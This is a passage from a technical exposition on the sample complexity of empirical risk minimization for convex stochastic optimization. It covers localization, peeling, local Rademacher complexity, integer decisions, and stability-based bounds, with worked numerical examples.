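A convex function bounded on K′ cannot be steep on K, because a steep rise would continue at least as steeply to the edge of K′ and exceed the bound. F_S is therefore Lipschitz on K, with a constant that does not grow with m. The net argument from the covering proof then extends convergence from finitely many points to all of K. Finitely many such boxes cover any other compact set.

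Convergence of convex functions can fail to be uniform up to the boundary. For example, the functions x^m on the interval from 0 to 1 tend to zero at every point below 1 as m grows, but always equal 1 at x = 1. Epi-convergence can handle solutions on the boundary, and King and Wets established it for convex losses under very simple assumptions in *Epi-Consistency of Convex Stochastic Programs*.

Hjort and Pollard's second lemma keeps the minimizer from escaping. Suppose F is finite and convex on all of d-dimensional space and has a unique minimizer x*. Fix a radius r > 0 and define

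h = the minimum of F(y) − F(x*) over all y at distance exactly r from x*,

Δ = the maximum of |F_S(x) − F(x)| over all x within distance r of x*.

The sphere of radius r is compact and F is continuous, so F attains its minimum on the sphere. Since x* is the only minimizer of F, h is positive. Δ tends to zero by the first lemma. Now take a sample large enough that Δ < h/2. For every y on the sphere,

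F_S(y) − F_S(x*) ≥ F(y) − F(x*) − 2Δ ≥ h − 2Δ > 0.

The empirical objective is therefore higher on the whole sphere than at its center. Let x be any point outside the sphere, at distance l > r from x*, and let y be the point where the segment from x* to x crosses the sphere. Then y = (1 − r/l)x* + (r/l)x, and convexity gives

F_S(y) ≤ (1 − r/l)F_S(x*) + (r/l)F_S(x).

Rearranging,

F_S(x) − F_S(x*) ≥ (l/r)[F_S(y) − F_S(x*)] ≥ (l/r)(h − 2Δ) > 0.

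So every point outside the sphere has a higher empirical loss than x*, and ERM returns a point within distance r of x*. Since r was arbitrary, x̂ converges to x*. The proof compares F_S with F only inside the ball. Farther out, F_S can differ from F by any amount without affecting the result, because convexity means F_S keeps rising.

The same argument works on a closed convex domain X as long as the losses are finite and convex on the whole space, because the segment from x* to x stays in X. It also works when F has several minimizers, provided they form a bounded set. The points at distance r from the set then replace the sphere, and x̂ converges to the set. The argument can fail if the set of minimizers is unbounded. For example, if f(x; z) = zx on the whole line and z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then F is zero everywhere, but F_S is a line with nonzero slope, and so has no minimum,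 unless the sample contains equal numbers of +1 and −1. The textbook *Lectures on Stochastic Programming* by Shapiro, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński gives a version of the theorem that uses epi-convergence and therefore allows losses that are infinite in places.

With some extra conditions, Hjort and Pollard also obtain the limiting distribution of the error. They stretch the region around x* by a factor of √m and show that, at each point, the rescaled empirical objective approaches a quadratic function with a random linear term. The two lemmas then imply that the minimizers of these two functions are close. For the median, they need only a density p that is positive and continuous at the population median μ. The scaled error √m(x̂ − μ) is then approximately normal with variance 1/(4p(μ)²). For 100 draws from the standard Cauchy distribution, this gives x̂ a standard deviation of about 0.16, although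 F is infinite everywhere before anchoring.

According to *On semi-continuity and continuity of the smallest and largest minimizing point* (2023), limit theorems for minimizers of random convex functions require only that the functions' values at each finite set of points converge in distribution. The paper also covers limit functions with more than one minimizer. Without convexity, limit theorems for minimizers take more work.

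### Sample size and infinite dimension

Hjort and Pollard's second lemma gives an inequality that holds at every sample size:

P(|x̂ − x*| ≥ r) ≤ P(Δ ≥ h/2).

But h and the distribution of Δ both depend on the unknown distribution of z, and the limit theorem shows only that the right-hand side tends to zero. To get a sample size, one needs a bound on Δ and some knowledge of how fast F rises around x*. Finite-sample proofs get these from further assumptions.

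ERM can be consistent for every distribution in a family and still have no finite sample complexity over that family. Avetisyan and colleagues give the example of estimating the probability x* of an event by maximum likelihood, where x* lies strictly between 0 and 1. The loss is −log x if the event occurs and −log(1 − x) if it does not, and ERM returns the observed frequency, which converges to x*. But with probability (1 − x*)^m the event never occurs in m draws, so ERM returns zero and its expected loss is infinite. With x* = 0.001 and a thousand draws, this happens 37 percent of the time. For any m ≥ 2, the probability is at least 1/4 when x* = 1/m. So m_ERM(ε, δ) is infinite for every δ below 1/4, although the loss is convex and ERM is consistent for every x*.

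In infinite dimension, both of Hjort and Pollard's lemmas can fail because closed and bounded sets need not be compact. In the space of sequences x = (x₁, x₂, …) whose squares have a finite sum, the unit vectors e_k, with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, are all √2 apart, so no subsequence of them converges. The convex functions g_k(x) = x_k² tend to zero at every fixed x as k grows, because the coordinates of x tend to zero. But g_k(e_k) = 1 for every k, so the convergence is not uniform on the unit ball.

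The rise h can also be zero. The function F(x) = x₁² + x₂²/2 + x₃²/3 + … has its unique minimum at zero, but F(e_k) = 1/k, so on the unit sphere F comes arbitrarily close to its minimum value. A tiny sampling error could move the minimizer a distance of 1 from x*. The excess risk at e_k would still be small for large k, but the proof of consistency no longer works.

Consistency proofs in infinite dimensions therefore need additional structure. *Sample-Based Consistency in Infinite-Dimensional Conic-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies problems in which x enters the random part of the objective only through Bx, where B is a linear operator that turns a weak form of convergence into convergence in norm. One such operator on the sequence space divides the kth coordinate by k. It shrinks e_k to a vector of length 1/k. On the unit ball, g_k(Bx) = x_k²/k² is at most 1/k², so these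 functions converge uniformly there.

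## Finite-sample proofs that control the error only near the minimizer

Under assumptions about the sampling error near x* and how fast F rises there, Hjort and Pollard's convexity argument gives an explicit number of samples that suffices, which can be far smaller than the number uniform convergence requires. Learning theorists call this technique localization.

Cheng and colleagues describe this approach as using fewer samples to approximate F in a small neighborhood of its minimizer. The neighborhood is a set of decisions x. The data are values of z, still drawn independently from the same unknown distribution, so collecting them doesn't require knowing x*. Each draw fixes the loss of every decision. In the stocking problem, a day with demand for 80 units determines what an order of 10, 90 or 500 units would have cost. ERM also still minimizes F_S over the whole domain. Only the proof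 changes. It requires a sample large enough to make F_S accurate near x*, and it uses some other property, such as convexity, to show that the minimizer of F_S doesn't lie elsewhere.

### A squared loss on a long interval

In the earlier problem of estimating a mean, z has mean θ and variance 1, and z̄ is the sample average. If we halve the loss to f(x; z) = (x − z)²/2 and limit the domain to the interval from −1000 to 1000, the anchored sampling error at x is x(θ − z̄), and its largest absolute value on the interval is 1000 · |z̄ − θ|. When z̄ lies in the interval, ERM returns z̄, which has excess risk (z̄ − θ)²/2.

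With m = 100, the sample average typically differs from θ by about 0.1. The uniform error is then about 100, and the excess risk is about 0.005. The three-line proof guarantees only that the excess risk is at most 200. To guarantee 0.005 with the same proof, the sample average would have to be within 0.0000025 of θ, which takes about 160 billion draws.

The large errors do no harm because they occur where F is very high. Take θ = 0 and z̄ = 0.1. At x = 1000 the error is 100, but F is 500,000 above its minimum. At x = 0.1 the error is only 0.01, but F is just 0.005 above its minimum, so the error makes F_S lower there than at θ. At any x, the error in F_S(x) − F_S(θ) is 0.1 · |x − θ| and the rise in F is (x − θ)²/2, so the error can exceed the rise only within 0.2 of θ.

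### Why convexity excludes the rest of the domain

For convex losses, we can turn this comparison into a proof that uses F_S only on a surface around x*. Suppose the domain is convex and F is continuous. As in the covering proof, let

G(x) = [F_S(x) − F_S(x*)] − [F(x) − F(x*)].

Let the boundary be the set of points y whose excess risk is exactly ε, and suppose that on some sample G(y) > −ε at every boundary point. Then

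F_S(y) − F_S(x*) = ε + G(y) > 0,

so the empirical loss is higher everywhere on the boundary than at x*.

Suppose a point x has excess risk greater than ε. The excess risk changes continuously from zero to more than ε along the segment from x* to x, so the segment crosses the boundary at some point y. F_S is higher at y than at x*, and because F_S is convex, it is higher still at x. ERM therefore cannot return x, so any point it returns has excess risk at most ε.

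This is Hjort and Pollard's second lemma with a level surface of F in place of a sphere. The surface depends only on F, not on the sample, so concentration inequalities apply to it without the selection problem that x̂ creates. The proof also works however much F_S overestimates F on the surface. If G(y) is above −ε/2 everywhere on the surface, every point outside it has an empirical loss more than ε/2 above F_S(x*), so a solver that stops within ε/2 of the minimum of F_S also returns a point inside the surface.

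In the squared-loss example, the boundary consists of the two points θ ± √(2ε), where the error has size √(2ε) · |z̄ − θ|. With |z̄ − θ| = 0.1, the error is below ε whenever ε > 0.02. The argument therefore bounds the excess risk by 0.02, four times its actual value of 0.005. The bound is loose because the argument excludes only points where F_S is higher than at x*, and the minimum of F_S is lower than its value at x*. Accuracy on the boundary is sufficient, but in infinite dimension ERM can succeed without it.

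### From the boundary to a sample size

Strong convexity limits how far away the boundary can be. Let |x − y| denote the distance between two points, and let x_t = (1 − t)x* + tx be a point on the segment from x* to x. If F is strongly convex with curvature μ, then

F(x*) ≤ F(x_t) ≤ (1 − t)F(x*) + tF(x) − (μ/2)t(1 − t)|x − x*|².

Subtracting F(x*), dividing by t and letting t tend to zero gives

F(x) − F(x*) ≥ (μ/2)|x − x*|².

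This also holds when x* lies on the edge of the domain. Every point with excess risk ε is therefore within √(2ε/μ) of x*.

Next we need the size of the error inside that radius. Let σ be the noise scale of loss differences, meaning that the random part of f(x; z) − f(y; z) behaves at worst like a normal variable with standard deviation σ|x − y|. Averaging over m draws divides this by √m. Cheng and colleagues' multi-scale version of the covering argument bounds the error at all points within distance r of x* simultaneously. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most a constant times

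σ r √((d + log(1/δ))/m).

Substitute r = √(2ε/μ) and require the result to be below ε. The sample size needed is of order

σ²(d + log(1/δ))/(με).

With r = R, the same bound guarantees uniform convergence over a domain of radius R from on the order of σ²R²(d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples. Localization replaces R² with 2ε/μ, so this sample size no longer depends on R and scales as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

A d-dimensional version of the example shows that both rates are properties of the problem, not artifacts of the proof. Let the loss be f(x; z) = μ|x|²/2 − z·x, where the coordinates of z are independent with variance σ². If both minimizers lie in the interior of the domain, then x* = E[z]/μ and x̂ = z̄/μ, so ERM's excess risk is |z̄ − E[z]|²/(2μ), which averages σ²d/(2μm). The largest anchored error over a ball of radius R is R · |z̄ − E[z]|, which is typically about Rσ√(d/m). With d = 10, σ = μ =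 1 and R = 10, ERM reaches an average excess risk of 0.01 with 500 draws, while reducing the largest anchored error to 0.01 takes about ten million.

If z is normal, the excess risk in this example also varies little from sample to sample when d is large. Its standard deviation is √(2/d) times its mean, or 45 percent of the mean for d = 10 and 4.5 percent for d = 1,000. *On concentration for (regularized) empirical risk minimization* (van de Geer and Wainwright, 2015) proves similar results for least squares with convex penalties and for some other losses, showing that the normalized risk of the empirical minimizer concentrates around a single value.

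### How the rise of F sets the rate

The factor 1/ε is specific to quadratic growth. Suppose instead that F(x) − F(x*) is at least c|x − x*|^p for some power p ≥ 1. The boundary then lies within (ε/c)^(1/p) of x*, and the same calculation gives a sample size of order

σ²(d + log(1/δ)) · (ε/c)^(2/p)/ε².

For p = 4 this grows like 1/ε^(3/2). As p increases, F becomes flatter around x* and the rate approaches the 1/ε² of uniform convergence, so localization improves the rate less.

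For p = 1 the formula doesn't depend on ε. A sample of order σ²(d + log(1/δ))/c² is enough for every ε, so ERM finds x* exactly with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, let the loss be |x − z|, where z is 0 with probability 0.6 and +1 or −1 with probability 0.2 each. F rises from its minimum at 0 with slope 0.6 in both directions. ERM returns the sample median, and with 25 draws the median is exactly 0 unless at least 13 of them are +1 or at least 13 are −1. The probability that either happens is less than 1 in 1,000.

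### Peeling

The convexity argument works because F_S cannot come back down beyond the boundary. Without convex losses, F_S can decrease again there, and F itself may have a distant point nearly as good as x*, in which case localization may not help. But if F does rise away from x*, a technique called peeling can replace the convexity argument.

Peeling divides the points with excess risk above ε into shells, the first with excess risk between ε and 2ε, the second between 2ε and 4ε, and so on. A point x in the kth shell has excess risk above 2^(k−1)ε, so it can have a lower empirical loss than x* only if F_S underestimates F(x) − F(x*) by more than 2^(k−1)ε. If F grows at least quadratically away from x*, the shells fit in balls around x* whose radii grow by a factor of √2 from one shell to the next. The bound on the sampling error grows by about the same factor, while the error we can tolerate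 doubles, so the requirement is hardest to meet in the first shell.

In the squared-loss example with θ = 0 and ε = 0.02, 25 shells cover the interval. In the last shell, ERM would still work with an error of about 335,000, but the actual error is about 100.

A proof by peeling has to keep the total failure probability over all regions below δ. Cheng and colleagues number the regions from k = 0 and allow region k to fail with probability δ · exp(−(k + 1)²). These probabilities add up to less than 0.4δ, even over infinitely many regions. This choice adds (k + 1)² to log(1/δ) in the error bound, but the tolerance grows with k by more than enough to offset it.

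Their result is a relative error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

−G(x) ≤ ½[F(x) − F(x*)] + s for every x in the domain,

where s is a small number that depends on m. Since F_S(x̂) ≤ F_S(x*), the excess risk of x̂ is at most −G(x̂). It is therefore at most half of itself plus s, and so at most 2s. Unlike the convexity argument, peeling does control the error over the whole domain, but it allows the error at each point to grow in proportion to the excess risk there.

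### Local Rademacher complexity

The sampling-error bound used so far depends on the dimension and on distances between decisions. Many learning problems have no useful dimension, or have losses that depend on the decision in a complicated way. *Local Rademacher complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) developed a version of localization for such problems, building on work by the statistician Pascal Massart.

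Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of decisions can fit noise. Attach an independent random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each sampled value zᵢ, and take the average over samples and signs of

the largest value of (1/m) · [s₁f(x; z₁) + … + sₘf(x; zₘ)] over x.

The Rademacher complexity is large if, for most assignments of positive and negative signs to the samples, some decision has high losses on the positive samples and low losses on the negative ones. The expected largest gap between the empirical risk F_S and the population risk F is at most about twice this complexity.

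Computed over the whole domain, the complexity cannot give a bound on excess risk better than order 1/√m, which corresponds to 1/ε² samples. Bartlett and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it counts decisions ERM is unlikely to choose. A local version includes only the decisions x for which the loss difference f(x; z) − f(x*; z) has variance at most r. To use it, one needs to know that decisions with small excess risk also have small variance, so they assume that for some constant B

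Var[f(x; z) − f(x*; z)] ≤ B · [F(x) − F(x*)].

Strong convexity implies this condition. The variance of the loss difference is at most σ²|x − x*|², which is at most 2σ²/μ times the excess risk, so B = 2σ²/μ works. The condition also holds in classification when some rule makes no mistakes. The loss difference is then 0 or 1, and the variance of such a variable never exceeds its mean, so B = 1 works. This is why learning takes on the order of 1/ε samples, up to a logarithmic factor, rather than 1/ε² when a perfect rule exists.

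Let ψ(r) be an upper bound on B times the local complexity at variance level r, chosen so that ψ(r) never decreases and ψ(r)/√r never increases. There is then exactly one positive r* with ψ(r*) = r*. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most

12r*/B + (11w + 10B) · log(1/δ)/m,

where w is the width of an interval that contains all the loss differences. (For these constants, ψ must also cover scaled-down copies of the loss differences.) If the loss differences lie in a d-dimensional space of functions, we can take ψ(r) = B√(rd/m). Then r* = B²d/m, and the first term is 12Bd/m. With B = 2σ²/μ, this is again of order σ²d/(μm).

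Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization*, explains where the fixed point comes from. Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1, and let U(s) be a high-probability bound on the error in comparing any two decisions whose excess risk is at most s. Every decision has excess risk at most 1, so U(1) bounds the error over the whole domain, and the excess risk of x̂ is at most U(1). So x̂ belongs to the smaller set of decisions with excess risk at most U(1), where the errors are smaller, and its excess risk is therefore also at most U(U(1)). We can repeat this step any number of times, and each repetition adds a small failure probability.

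For instance, if U(s) = √(0.0001s), the successive bounds are 0.01, 0.001, 0.00032, 0.00018 and 0.00013, approaching the fixed point 0.0001. Ordinary uniform convergence gives only the first bound. The later steps use the same sample and improve the bound nearly a hundredfold.

Koltchinskii also compared the empirical excess risk, F_S(x) minus the minimum of F_S, with the true excess risk. With high probability, their ratio is close to 1 for all decisions simultaneously, above a threshold that depends on m. For any level s above the threshold, every decision with empirical excess risk at most s has true excess risk at most 2s. So F_S can be accurate in relative terms across the whole domain even when its absolute errors are very large.

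The method gives poor bounds when F has several minimizers. Suppose a fair coin determines z, and one decision has loss 1 on heads and 0 on tails, while another has the reverse. Both have expected loss 1/2, but the variance of their loss difference is 1. The error in comparing them is of order 1/√m at every stage of the iteration, so the bound never falls below that order. ERM has no excess risk here, since both decisions are optimal. Koltchinskii introduced finer measures of the set of near-minimizers for such cases.

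### Localizing the gradient

If the loss is smooth, the error can be split differently. A loss is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Jin, 2017) splits the error in the gradient of F_S at x into the error in the change of the gradient from x* to x, which shrinks as x approaches x*, and the error in the gradient at x*. Since x* does not depend on the sample, an ordinary concentration inequality bounds the second part without a net.

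In the squared-loss example, the first part is always zero. The gradient of (x − z)²/2 is x − z, so its change between two points doesn't depend on z. All the sampling error comes from the empirical gradient at x*, which equals θ − z̄.

Zhang and colleagues assumed convex, smooth, nonnegative losses on a bounded domain and a strongly convex F. Write κ = L/μ for the condition number and F* for the minimum of F. Up to logarithmic factors, they bounded ERM's excess risk by order d/m + κF*/m. Once m exceeds κd, again up to logarithmic factors, strong convexity absorbs the first part of the gradient error, and the bound improves to order

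1/(μm²) + κF*/m.

A small F* helps because a nonnegative smooth loss has a small gradient wherever it is close to zero, so there is little noise at x*. If F* = 0, using ten times as many samples reduces the bound by a factor of 100. Zhu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)*, later removed the requirement that m grow with the dimension. They used stability (replacing one sampled value barely changes the outcome) instead of uniform control of the gradients.

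### Decisions restricted to whole numbers

Cheng and colleagues applied localization to a problem where uniform convergence is impossible at any sample size. A decision can be any point in d dimensions with integer coordinates, however large. The losses are μ-strongly convex and L-smooth.

Such losses cannot also be Lipschitz on an unbounded domain, because curvature makes them steeper and steeper. Cheng and colleagues therefore limit the noise in loss differences instead of the slope of the losses. Their sub-Gaussian increment condition requires, for all decisions x and y and every number λ,

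E exp(λ[f(x; z) − f(y; z) − F(x) + F(y)]) ≤ exp(λ²σ²|x − y|²/2).

The right-hand side is the value for a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ|x − y|, so the condition gives the noise scale σ a precise meaning. If the losses are Lipschitz with constant 1, the condition holds with σ = 1. It also holds for logistic regression with a quadratic penalty, a standard method for predicting labels, if the data vectors have length at most σ. The penalty grows without bound, but it cancels from the condition because it is not random.

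Without some condition of this kind, no algorithm can guarantee success. For the earlier loss (x − z)²/2, let z be 10 with probability 2 percent and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.2, but 100 draws are all zero with probability 13 percent. ERM then returns 0, with an excess risk of 0.02. The same failure can occur with a larger sample if we make the nonzero value rarer and larger. Other algorithms have the same problem. Each returns some decision a when the sample contains only zeros, and we can choose a distribution whose mean is far from a but which still produces only zeros with probability above δ.

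Under the increment condition, Cheng and colleagues first considered the integer points in a box, with every coordinate between −W and W for a whole number W ≥ 1. The sample complexity of anchored uniform convergence is of order

σ²W²d(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

The lower bound uses the loss μ|x|²/2 − z·x, where the coordinates of z are independent normal variables with mean zero. If z̄ is the sample mean of z, the anchored error at x is |z̄·x|, and its maximum over the box is W times the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of z̄. The sample size needed to keep this maximum small therefore grows with W, and no finite sample is enough over all integer points.

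ERM needs only a finite sample. For ε up to μd, order

σ²κd(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

samples are enough over all the integer points. Cheng and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, for dimension at least 2, δ at most 1/4 and ε below a small multiple of μd. When the decisions instead range over a closed convex set, which may be the whole space, they obtained order σ²(d + log(1/δ))/(με) for ERM, the same rate as in the convexity argument.

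The squared loss with θ = 0.51 and variance 1 shows why integer decisions require an extra factor of 1/ε in the sample size. The best integer is 1, and choosing 0 instead raises the expected loss by 0.01. ERM chooses 1 when z̄ is above 0.5, a threshold only 0.01 below θ, and it takes 10,000 draws to bring the standard error of z̄ down to 0.01. If x can be any real number, 50 draws are enough for an average excess risk of 0.01. The excess risk of a real-valued decision is half its squared distance from θ, so it is very small near θ. Two integers with nearly equal expected losses are still at least one unit apart, so the noise in comparing them doesn't shrink with ε.

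Near-ties can also be much farther apart than one unit, which is where the factor κ comes from. Cheng and colleagues' lower bound uses long, narrow valleys such as

F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 10x₂)² + 400(x₂ − ½)².

The minimizer over the reals is (5, ½). Among integer points, (0, 0) and (10, 1) tie at a value of 100, and every other integer point has a value of at least 101. Suppose a slight tilt of F makes one of the two better by 0.04. Since they are about 10 units apart, the noise in their loss difference has a standard deviation of about 10σ. With σ = 1, reducing the standard error to 0.04 takes about 63,000 draws, compared with 625 for two points one unit apart.

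The upper bound rests on a limit to how far apart such points can be. Let u be the minimizer of F over all real vectors. Rounding each coordinate of u gives an integer point within √d/2 of u, and smoothness implies that F there is at most Ld/8 above F(u). The best integer point x* is at least as good, so by strong convexity it lies within ½√(κd) of u. The same reasoning shows that every integer point with excess risk at most s lies within

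2√(κd + s/μ)

of x*. For real-valued decisions the corresponding radius is √(2s/μ), which tends to zero with s. Here it never falls below 2√(κd). Using a radius of this order in the error bound gives the rate for ERM.

The increment condition applies only to integer points, but the segment in the convexity argument usually crosses the boundary at a non-integer point, so Cheng and colleagues used peeling instead. In a bounded box, the factor κ in ERM's sample complexity becomes the smaller of κ and W², because near-optimal points cannot be farther apart than the box allows. Localization therefore reduces the order of the sample size only when κ is smaller than W². Otherwise, near-optimal points can be as far apart as the box allows, and ERM needs as many samples as uniform convergence, up to a constant factor.

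## A counterexample in which minimization succeeds without even local uniform convergence

Localization requires F_S to be accurate near x*, at least relative to how far F has risen above F(x*). In infinite dimensions, ERM can succeed without this accuracy. In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a convex problem in which ERM finds x* even though, however large the sample, F_S reflects almost none of F's rise at some points arbitrarily close to x*. They built it by modifying a simpler problem in which ERM fails.

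### A distance with missing coordinates

Suppose we want to find the center of a cloud of points in d dimensions, but each observation has some coordinates missing. A draw z consists of a point c and a list α of d zeros and ones, where αᵢ = 0 means that coordinate i is missing. The loss at x is the distance from x to c, measured over the coordinates that are present:

f(x; c, α) = ‖α∗(x − c)‖.

Here ∗ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The domain is the unit ball, so R = 1. Each loss is convex and Lipschitz with constant 1.

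Now let c be 0 in every draw, and let the αᵢ be independent fair coin flips. Then x* = 0, and its expected loss is zero. At the unit vector e_j, the loss is 1 if coordinate j is present and 0 if it is missing, so F(e_j) = 1/2.

Call a coordinate unseen if it is missing from all m draws. For any given coordinate, this has probability 2^(−m). With d = 2^m coordinates, the probability that at least one is unseen is

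1 − (1 − 2^(−m))^(2^m) > 1 − 1/e > 0.63.

For m = 10 samples and d = 1,024 coordinates, the probability that at least one coordinate is unseen is 63.2 percent. With ten times as many coordinates, it is 99.995 percent. If coordinate j is unseen, then F_S(e_j) = 0. The loss is never negative, so e_j minimizes F_S, and ERM may return it even though its expected loss is 1/2.

For a fixed d, the failure becomes unlikely as m grows. With 20 draws instead of 10, the chance of an unseen coordinate among 1,024 falls to about 0.1 percent. (Later constructions make ERM fail in dimension only proportional to m.) To construct a single problem in which the failure persists at every sample size, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used the space of infinite sequences whose squares have a finite sum. Because there are infinitely many coordinates, some are unseen with probability one for any m.

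F_S is also zero at x*, so one might blame the failure on the tie. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues broke the tie the wrong way by adding to every loss the small term

0.01 · [(x₁ − 1)²/2 + (x₂ − 1)²/4 + (x₃ − 1)²/8 + …].

At any point of length less than 1, an unseen coordinate x_j is below 1, and raising it slightly lowers F_S. The minimizer of F_S, which is now unique, therefore has length 1. At such a point ‖α∗x‖ is at most 1, so ‖α∗x‖ ≥ ‖α∗x‖², and the expectation of ‖α∗x‖² is ½‖x‖² = ½. ERM's expected loss is thus at least 1/2 on every sample, while F(0) is 0.01.

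Other algorithms can solve these problems. One is Zinkevich's online gradient method, which takes a small downhill step on the loss of each draw in turn. For convex losses with Lipschitz constant L on a domain of diameter D, Avetisyan and colleagues bound the excess risk of the average of its positions by

(LD/√m) · [1 + √(2 log(1/δ))]

with probability at least 1 − δ. For L = 1, D = 2, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.07 in any dimension, including infinite dimension.

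### Adding curvature

The repair is to add a quadratic term:

f(x; c, α) = ‖α∗(x − c)‖ + (μ/2)‖x‖², with 0 < μ < 1.

Each loss is now strongly convex with curvature μ, and Lipschitz on the unit ball with constant 1 + μ. Keep the same distribution, with c = 0, and move a distance t from x* = 0 along an unseen coordinate j. Then

F(te_j) = t/2 + μt²/2,

F_S(te_j) = μt²/2.

The sampling error is t/2 for every m. At t = 1 it is 1/2, so uniform convergence fails. Anchoring the losses at the origin doesn't change this error, because every loss is already zero there.

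The same calculation rules out uniform convergence near the minimizer. For any ε up to 1, the point εe_j has excess risk below ε, and the error there is ε/2. So if we restrict the domain to points with excess risk at most ε, the largest error over what is left never falls below ε/2, no matter how much data we collect. With μ = 0.1, the values along an unseen coordinate are:

| Distance t | Expected loss F | Empirical loss F_S | Error |
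|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0505 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.005005 | 0.000005 | 0.005 |

The error shrinks as t shrinks, as it must for any Lipschitz loss, but it grows relative to the rise of F as we approach x*. It makes up 91 percent of the rise at t = 1, 99 percent at t = 0.1 and 99.9 percent at t = 0.01.

The standard forms of localization fail here. Peeling requires the error to be at most half the excess risk plus a small number s. At t = 1 the error is 0.5 and half the excess risk is 0.275, so s is at least 0.225 at every sample size, and the resulting guarantee, 2s, is at least 0.45. Koltchinskii's iteration also fails, because repeating its first step can't shrink the bound. With probability one, some coordinate k is present in every draw, and F_S(te_k) is t + μt²/2. The points te_j and te_k have the same excess risk, t/2 + μt²/2, but their values under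 F_S differ by t, so the error in comparing them is larger than their excess risk.

Cheng and colleagues cite the 2009 paper in support of localization. That paper's example shows that even local uniform convergence isn't necessary for ERM, because ERM succeeds there although F_S is inaccurate in every neighborhood of the minimizer.

ERM succeeds here because the origin is the unique minimizer of F_S on every sample, since every loss is zero there and at least μ‖x‖²/2 elsewhere. At distance t from the origin along an unseen coordinate, F_S exceeds its minimum by only μt²/2. At t = 0.01 this margin is a thousandth of the corresponding difference in F, but ERM only needs it to be positive. The convexity argument's condition, that F_S be higher than F_S(x*) everywhere on the boundary, also holds by this margin. It holds because F_S is itself curved, and we could not have derived it from any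 bound on the distance between F_S and F.

### Replacing one observation

When c = 0, we can see directly that ERM works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that it works for every distribution of c and α, and for any other strongly convex Lipschitz losses, by adapting a stability argument that Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced in 2002. The argument is based on how far the minimizer moves when one sampled value changes.

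Let x̂ minimize F_S. Replace the sampled value zᵢ by a fresh independent draw z′, write F_S′ for the new empirical objective, and let x̂′ be its minimizer. The two objectives differ in one term out of m, so

F_S(x̂′) − F_S(x̂) = (1/m)[f(x̂′; zᵢ) − f(x̂; zᵢ)] + (1/m)[f(x̂; z′) − f(x̂′; z′)] + [F_S′(x̂′) − F_S′(x̂)].

The last bracket is at most zero, because x̂′ minimizes F_S′. If the losses have Lipschitz constant L, each of the first two terms is at most (L/m)‖x̂′ − x̂‖. Strong convexity of F_S gives a lower bound on the left-hand side:

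(μ/2)‖x̂′ − x̂‖² ≤ F_S(x̂′) − F_S(x̂) ≤ (2L/m)‖x̂′ − x̂‖.

Dividing by ‖x̂′ − x̂‖ gives

‖x̂′ − x̂‖ ≤ 4L/(μm).

Replacing one observation therefore moves the minimizer by a distance of at most order 1/m, much as replacing one of m numbers between 0 and 1 moves their average by at most 1/m. By the Lipschitz property, the loss at the minimizer changes by at most 4L²/(μm) for every z. Avetisyan and colleagues also apply strong convexity to F_S′, which makes the last bracket at most −(μ/2)‖x̂′ − x̂‖² and halves both bounds.

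To get from stability to excess risk, compare the two points on the fresh draw z′. ERM chose x̂ without seeing z′, so the average of f(x̂; z′) is the average of F(x̂). But z′ belongs to the sample that produced x̂′, exactly as zᵢ belongs to the sample that produced x̂. So f(x̂′; z′) has the same average as f(x̂; zᵢ), and averaging over i turns this into the average of F_S(x̂). The two losses on z′ differ by at most 4L²/(μm), and therefore

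E[F(x̂) − F_S(x̂)] ≤ 4L²/(μm).

Since x̂ minimizes F_S, we also have E[F_S(x̂)] ≤ E[F_S(x*)] = F(x*). Adding the two inequalities gives

E[F(x̂) − F(x*)] ≤ 4L²/(μm).

The dimension doesn't appear in the bound. For the example with μ = 0.1 and 10,000 draws, L is 1.1 and the bound is just under 0.005, although the uniform error is at least 0.5. Like the three-line proof, this proof compares F_S with F only at x̂ and x*, but it uses stability to bound the average error at x̂ directly, without bounding the error at every value x̂ could have taken.

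In the original problem without curvature, stability fails as badly as it can. Suppose ERM returns e_j for an unseen coordinate j. With probability 1/2, coordinate j is present in the fresh draw z′. Including z′ in the sample then raises the empirical loss at e_j to 1/m, so e_j is no longer a minimizer, and ERM may instead return e_k for another unseen coordinate k, at distance √2 from e_j. In that case, one observation reduces the loss on z′ from 1 to 0.

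### From the average to high probability

A bound on the average excess risk gives a weak guarantee for a single sample. By Markov's inequality, the excess risk is at most

4L²/(δμm)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Cutting the failure probability by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many samples, whereas the covering bound depends on δ only through log(1/δ). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suspected that a logarithm would do here too, but left the question open.

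The difficulty is that F_S(x̂) fluctuates around F(x̂) by about 1/√m for reasons unrelated to stability. Even a rule that ignores the data and always returns the same point has an error of this size. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, considered losses between 0 and 1 and any algorithm for which replacing one observation changes the loss by at most γ. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between F and F_S at the algorithm's output is at most a constant times

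γ log(m) log(m/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/m).

For strongly convex losses, γ is of order 1/m, so the second term dominates and the bound on excess risk is only of order 1/√m.

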